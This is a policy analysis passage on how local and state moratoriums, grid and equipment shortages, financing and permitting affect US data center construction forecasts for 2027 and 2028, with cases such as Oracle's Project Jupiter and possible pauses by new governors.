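Knuhtsen and colleagues consider a project past its riskiest stage once it has at least two, and preferably all three, of land control, a definite power source, and permits. Many announced projects have none of these. In April 2026, the firm judged that 311 GW of the more than 410 GW waiting to connect to Texas's main grid was "phantom" demand. When a county rejects one of these projects, it may not reduce the number of data centers built in the country.

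Most of the capacity due in 2027 is past that stage. Barkin and colleagues expect 33.8 GW in the 20 states with the most new capacity, and about three-quarters of it was under construction by November. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) identifies 40 campuses with more than 24 GW in advanced construction, most of them more than half finished. Its widely quoted forecast of more than 50 GW for 2027 is global, although Davis and Olson present it as a US figure.

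SemiAnalysis forecast 62.2 GW of new US capacity for 2028, but construction had not started on most of it by November. A one-year pause adopted in 2026 can stop an unstarted project from getting its permits in time to open in 2028. For example, without a pause, a developer that needs a rezoning in early 2027 and 18 months to build could open in late 2028. If the county accepts no applications until early 2028, the opening moves to late 2029.

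Developers have proposed far more data centers than they need for 2028, so losing some sites would not necessarily reduce the total built. But substitute sites must have power and a willing local government. As more places pause data center construction, it will be harder to replace a blocked site with one that can open in the same year.

### Shortages of power, equipment and money

Many data centers are late for reasons unrelated to residents or local officials. One California facility had waited six years for electricity by November 2025, according to Semafor's *US data centers sit dark as electrification lags* (2025). Knuhtsen and colleagues report that grid connections take seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas. Most essential electrical equipment takes more than a year to arrive, and one transformer part takes three to five years. In August 2026, Korolov reported in *Data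 center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* that power and other constraints were delaying more projects than moratoriums were.

Analysts also dispute how much capacity these shortages delay. In February, the data firm Sightline Climate estimated that up to half of the world's data centers due in 2026 could be late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Up to 11 GW showed no signs of construction. A later news report used Sightline's data to suggest that only about 5 GW of the 12 GW due in the US was being built. Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that two hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 GW. In six months, SemiAnalysis had changed its 2026 forecast by only about 1% for hyperscalers' own North American data centers and by less than 5% for leased ones.

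The effect of a local refusal on the number of data centers built nationally also depends on what is in short supply. If transformers are the limit, a developer that loses its site gives up its place in the manufacturer's queue, and another project gets the transformers sooner. The refusal then changes where a data center is built but has little effect on the national total. If usable sites are the limit, each refusal can reduce the total. Morgan Stanley thinks sites matter more than they used to (Lichtenberg 2026, *Capital alone no longer clears a site*).

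One project can face several of these problems at once. Project Jupiter, a $165 billion campus planned for Oracle in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, was originally going to run on two gas plants. The developer asked for permits to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year from each plant. Stricter federal rules apply at 250 tons. State regulators found that one plant could emit 521 tons and the other 388.

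In March 2026, the regulators postponed their decision from April to July and ordered a public hearing, citing about 7,155 public comments and the developer's plan to change its applications. In April, Oracle dropped the turbines in favor of fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons. But the fuel cells also need gas, and the state had refused to let a new pipeline cross its land. In May, federal regulators began a full review of the pipeline, which led SemiAnalysis to expect first power in 2029. In June, Oracle was still telling investors it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027.

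Opponents slowed the air permits and the other approvals, but the pipeline could have delayed the campus even without their opposition. No moratorium caused the delay. The project's price is higher than Data Center Watch's total for the whole first quarter, so including it could more than double a quarterly estimate of the cost of opposition.

Financing may now limit construction more than local opposition does. In November, SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of worldwide spending on AI chips in 2028 by 28%, to $758 billion. EconoTimes reports that slower revenue growth at AI companies and tighter financing contributed more to the cut than data center delays did.

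### Moving to other sites and expanding old ones

Hyperscalers usually control land in several places, so they can drop one site and continue at another. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that developers increasingly withdraw before a formal vote because opponents elsewhere could cite a public rejection. Developers then move to a friendlier place, submit a different design, or choose old industrial or unincorporated land that needs fewer approvals. After the governor canceled a site on state land in Salem, Oregon, the project's developers submitted plans for private land.

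These moves help explain why local opponents can often win while national construction keeps growing. They also make cancellation counts harder to interpret, because a canceled project may reappear in another county under another name.

Developers are also changing how they buy land. *Approaching US data centers in a new political environment* (2026), a guide for investors by the law firm Torys, recommends contracts that give buyers more time to investigate a site and let either side withdraw if zoning approval fails. These terms leave more of the risk with landowners, who may wait a year without completing a sale.

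Expanding an existing campus can be easier than building a new one because the site already has industrial zoning and a grid connection. Core Scientific, for example, planned to add 70 MW to its campus in Denton, Texas, though it did so well before the city considered a moratorium, so the plan was not a reaction to moratoriums. Expanding has since become riskier because the halts in New York and Oregon cover expansions.

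### Generating their own power

Amazon is backing a gas plant in Pecos County, Texas, that would power a single campus without the grid. Its permits allow up to 7.65 GW, more than three times the capacity that SemiAnalysis expected local moratoriums to delay. If the plant emitted the 33 million tons of carbon dioxide a year that its permits allow, it would be the most polluting power plant in the country, according to The Next Web.

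Amazon says the project "won't raise electricity costs for Texas families." This is plausible for power line costs, since the campus would not use the grid. But the plant would compete with utilities for gas and turbines, which could affect prices.

On-site plants still depend on state air permits, which held up Project Jupiter even without a statewide halt.

### Company pledges on bills and community payments

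Early in 2026, Microsoft pledged to pay more for the electricity its data centers use. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition told Heatmap the pledge was part of an industry effort to respond to residents' concerns. Meta agreed to cover the full cost of building and running a power plant that the utility Entergy will dedicate to the company, and Oracle agreed to supply batteries to support its load on the grid of DTE, a Michigan utility.

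Like the special rates for very large users, these agreements cover equipment but do less about regional power prices.

Microsoft has also paid for public infrastructure, including $31 million toward a water reuse plant in Quincy, Washington, that it leases to the city for $10 a year. Barkin and colleagues say developers have begun offering credits toward household electricity bills, and that Amazon Web Services and Google have started to give up nondisclosure agreements. Giving up these agreements is inexpensive and addresses objections to secrecy that payments can't resolve.

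Some officials doubt that any offer would be enough. Johnson County, Iowa, adopted a one-year moratorium in 2025 although no developer had shown serious interest in building there. County supervisor Jon Green, asked whether a responsible data center was possible, told Heatmap he was not sure developers could afford to build one. Caleb Max, head of a trade group that represents Oracle, conceded that living next to a data center is "not an ideal situation" and said neighbors needed to see more of the benefits.

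### Building abroad and spending at home

There is little evidence that local moratoriums are sending data centers abroad. SemiAnalysis's forecasts imply that the US will account for about three-quarters of the capacity added worldwide in 2027. Other countries have their own risks, and a company that loses a site in Ohio can move to another US county more easily than to the Persian Gulf. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain on March 7, 2026.

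Companies are still spending heavily. Iceotope's *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1* puts hyperscalers' 2026 capital spending at $785 billion and argues that moratoriums redirect the money instead of stopping it. Iceotope sells cooling equipment to data centers, so it has an interest in continued construction, but other evidence supports its view. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that by October 2026, companies had signed almost $1 trillion in noncancelable data center leases that year.

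Data Center Watch counted $198 billion in projects as blocked or delayed in the first half of 2026. That total equals about a quarter of the year's capital spending, but the comparison doesn't show how much of that spending opponents held up, because a project's announced price covers several years of work and many of the projects belonged to smaller developers that had not raised the money.

### What would increase the effect

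Developers cannot wait out a permanent ban. Brookings notes that only a few places have adopted long-term bans so far. More such bans would have little effect on national capacity in counties like Woodford, Kentucky, where nobody had proposed a data center. They would have a larger effect in places with spare grid capacity and large campuses that still need approvals.

A long halt in Texas is a larger risk. SemiAnalysis expected the state to have close to 30% of US capacity in 2028, or roughly 18 GW. Before the November election, Barkin and colleagues called a prolonged freeze on environmental permits there the biggest threat to their forecast. They estimated that the freeze could last eight months to a year if the election's winner kept it in place while the legislature wrote new rules.

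Governor Greg Abbott's office ended the permit halt soon after the election, so there was no continuous freeze. A new halt imposed by Gina Hinojosa when she takes office on January 19 would last more than four months if it ran until the legislative session ends on May 31, or more than seven if it ran until new laws take effect in September. Developers that get their permits before she takes office would be less exposed. Even projects that can keep building may struggle to raise money because, according to Torys, a Texas utility's promise to serve a site is "effectively worthless" until the grid audit ends.

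Other new governors could also impose pauses. *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026) counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or already imposed one. These states have 158.6 GW of planned capacity, including 88.4 GW in Texas, 21.9 GW in Ohio and 20.2 GW in Georgia. The 41% is not a forecast of lost capacity, because it is a share of everything developers have planned, much of which they will never build. Thomas expects the 56.7 GW under construction nationwide to be less exposed to pauses.

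Barkin and colleagues' figure for 2028 is more useful because it leaves out projects that SemiAnalysis considers unlikely. They calculated that about 30 GW due that year was in states where a candidate for governor wanted a pause. If the less restrictive candidate had won in each state, the exposed capacity would have been 5.7 GW. The 30 GW figure is a maximum, because many projects may already have permits or may not need them until a pause ends.

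The effect on construction depends as much on what the new rules require as on how many states adopt them. Ohio's incoming governor, Amy Acton, supports a moratorium that would apply until data centers meet conditions such as using union labor and paying all their utility costs. A well-funded developer could meet those conditions and continue building, as in Pennsylvania.

A moratorium in Virginia could also have a large effect, because the state is the biggest data center market and developers still plan many sites there. In October, a state senator proposed a three-year moratorium, which would be much harder to wait out than a typical local pause. A developer that needed approval in 2027 might not get it until 2030. If the moratorium worked like HB 1515, which failed earlier in 2026, projects that already had their rezonings and site plans could still go ahead.
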